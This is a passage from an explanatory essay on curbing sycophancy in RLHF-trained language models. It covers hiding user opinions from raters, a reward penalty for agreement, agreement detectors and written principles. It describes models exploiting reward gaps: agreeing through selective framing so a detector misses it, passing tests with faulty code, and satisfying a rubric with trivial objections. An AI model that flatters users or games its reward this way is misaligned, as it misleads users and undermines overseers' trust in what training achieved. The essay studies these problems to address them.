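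*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, also found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for evidence that supported their favourite option. According to Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), this bias is stronger in groups with a directive leader, where one would expect to find yes-men. A group may sometimes need both kinds of dissent. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found that groups became less inclined to keep putting money into a failing option when members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

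A chatbot told to criticize the user's plan is a devil's advocate, and users may discount its objections for the same reason people discount a human devil's advocate's. Rewarding a model for disagreement has another problem, because the easiest way to earn the reward is to disagree whether or not the user is right, as the critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment did.

Hiding the user's opinion from the grader avoids that problem. Many tests for sycophancy take a neutral question and add a line such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". A developer could let the model answer the full message but show the grader only the neutral question, so the grader can't reward agreement with a view it hasn't seen.

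Even when raters can't see the user's opinion, the answer may reveal it, for instance by opening with "You're right", so someone would have to edit the answer first. A rater who believes the same falsehood as the user will still prefer answers that confirm it. When someone asks whether to forgive a friend, their opinion of the friend is a large part of the question, so the advice is hard to judge without it. To test directly whether hiding the user's opinion helps, researchers could train two copies of a model on ratings of the same answers, one with ratings from people who could see the opinion and the other with ratings from people who couldn't.

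### Subtracting points for agreement

A developer can also leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction that would stop RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. On prompts where the user is mistaken, they subtract a penalty *λ* from the score of every answer that agrees:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r-\lambda a\qquad\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

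As before, *a* is 1 for an answer that agrees with the mistake and 0 for one that corrects it, *r* is the reward score and *β* is the optimization pressure. Among the answers the model gave before this training, *m*₁ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over those that agreed with the mistake, and *m*₀ is the average over those that corrected it. If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, training without the penalty wouldn't increase agreement, so the penalty is zero.

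In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scored one point more than every correction, and training with *β* = 1 raised agreement from 40% to 64%. The penalty in this case is exactly one point, which keeps agreement at 40%.

The formula is more useful when scores vary. Suppose that half of the agreeing answers score 0 and half score 2, while every correction scores 1. The averages are equal, so a developer who compared only those would see no need for a penalty. But training favours the agreeing answers that score 2. With *β* = 1, training raises agreement from 40% to 51%, and a penalty of 0.43 would prevent the increase. With *β* = 3, agreement rises to 87%, and the penalty has to be 0.77. The right penalty therefore depends on how hard the developer intends to train.

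This penalty changes the outcome of ordinary training less than any other way of keeping agreement from rising, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was before RLHF, which would take a larger penalty. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

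They proved these properties mathematically and did not train a model with the penalty. But they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that picking the highest-scoring of several answers by this adjusted reward produced less sycophancy.

### Detecting agreement

The penalty works only if a program can recognize agreement. Shapira and colleagues mention three options: asking another language model, training a small classifier, or training a probe that detects agreement from the model's internal activity. All of them make mistakes, because an answer can endorse a view implicitly. For example, when someone plainly wants to quit a job, the answer might list four reasons to quit and one to stay.

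A model under optimization pressure will tend to exploit those mistakes. The table shows a case in which every agreeing answer scores one point more than a correction. The detector catches open agreement, which then loses one point, but misses agreement through selective framing.

| Kind of answer | Before training | After, *β* = 1 | After, *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees openly | 30% | 26% | 10% |
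| Agrees through framing | 10% | 23% | 69% |
| Corrects the mistake | 60% | 51% | 21% |

Open agreement falls in both cases, so the penalty would appear to be working if judged by the detector's figures. But total agreement rises from 40% to 49% with light training and to 79% with heavy training.

The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, because a penalty applied to every prompt would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. On prompts where the scores are otherwise equal, a one-point penalty with *β* = 1 would cut a model's rate of agreement with correct users from 90% to 77%. A developer can look up the answers to trivia in advance, but not to questions about quarrels and career plans.

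### Results instead of opinions

Gujarat's repeat visits worked partly because a pollution reading doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Training gains the same advantage when rewards come from checkable outcomes. For example, a unit test runs a program and checks its output, so flattery doesn't affect the result.

The evidence on how such rewards affect sycophancy is mixed. They made Wen and colleagues' models far less misleading, but some models in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment still learned to copy other people's suggestions. The checker was right every time, so checking errors can't explain the copying.

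The copying never developed when the suggestions were no more accurate than guessing, which suggests a fairly easy precaution. A developer who trains on questions containing a user's opinion can make sure the opinion is wrong often enough that copying it is a poor strategy.

Models can also learn to satisfy checkable rewards without doing the task well, as when Wen and colleagues' programming model passed simple tests with faulty code. Such rewards may also encourage reward-seeking. Many questions have no outcome that can be checked soon enough to be useful, although simulated consequences can help with some of them.

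### Written standards

For everything else, an institution can write down what good work looks like. Instructors in Harvard's theatre, dance and music courses, where most grades have been A's, are now considering this because of the grade cap. One lecturer, Peter Simpson, has added a weekly writing assignment and marks for attendance and punctuality, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare* (2026). Students can now see why they got a B. But Simpson doesn't know how to grade a brilliant performer who neglects the written work, and he finds that students can get caught up in hitting "all the exact rubrics", which stifles the freedom that art needs.

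The counterpart in training is AI feedback based on written principles. In Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI method, a language model chooses which of two answers better follows a principle, and these choices help train the reward model. Developers can use a principle to instruct the grader not to reward agreement with a mistaken user, whereas they can't directly change the private tastes of thousands of raters. Anyone can read the principle and object to it, and developers who change it can have a model regrade all the answers without recruiting new raters.

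Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for such methods because it traces sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to how reward models learn them. But they didn't test whether written principles reduce sycophancy. An AI grader may have picked up the same bias toward agreement from its own training on human choices.

The principles also allow a new kind of flattery. A rubric for feedback on short stories might give one point each for naming a strength, naming a weakness, suggesting an improvement and keeping a friendly tone. A review that calls a dull story a triumph, objects to one comma and suggests deleting it would get full marks. A friendly review that explains why the plot doesn't work and how to fix it, but finds nothing to praise, would get three points. The rubric-based training described earlier went wrong in a similar way.

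Developers can add a criterion against trivial objections, and then another for the next problem that appears in the model's answers. They may also limit written principles to part of the training. In the original version of Constitutional AI, the model compared answers only for harmlessness, and people still judged which were more helpful. Flattery is rarely obviously harmful and can easily look helpful, so the human judgements were more likely to reward it.
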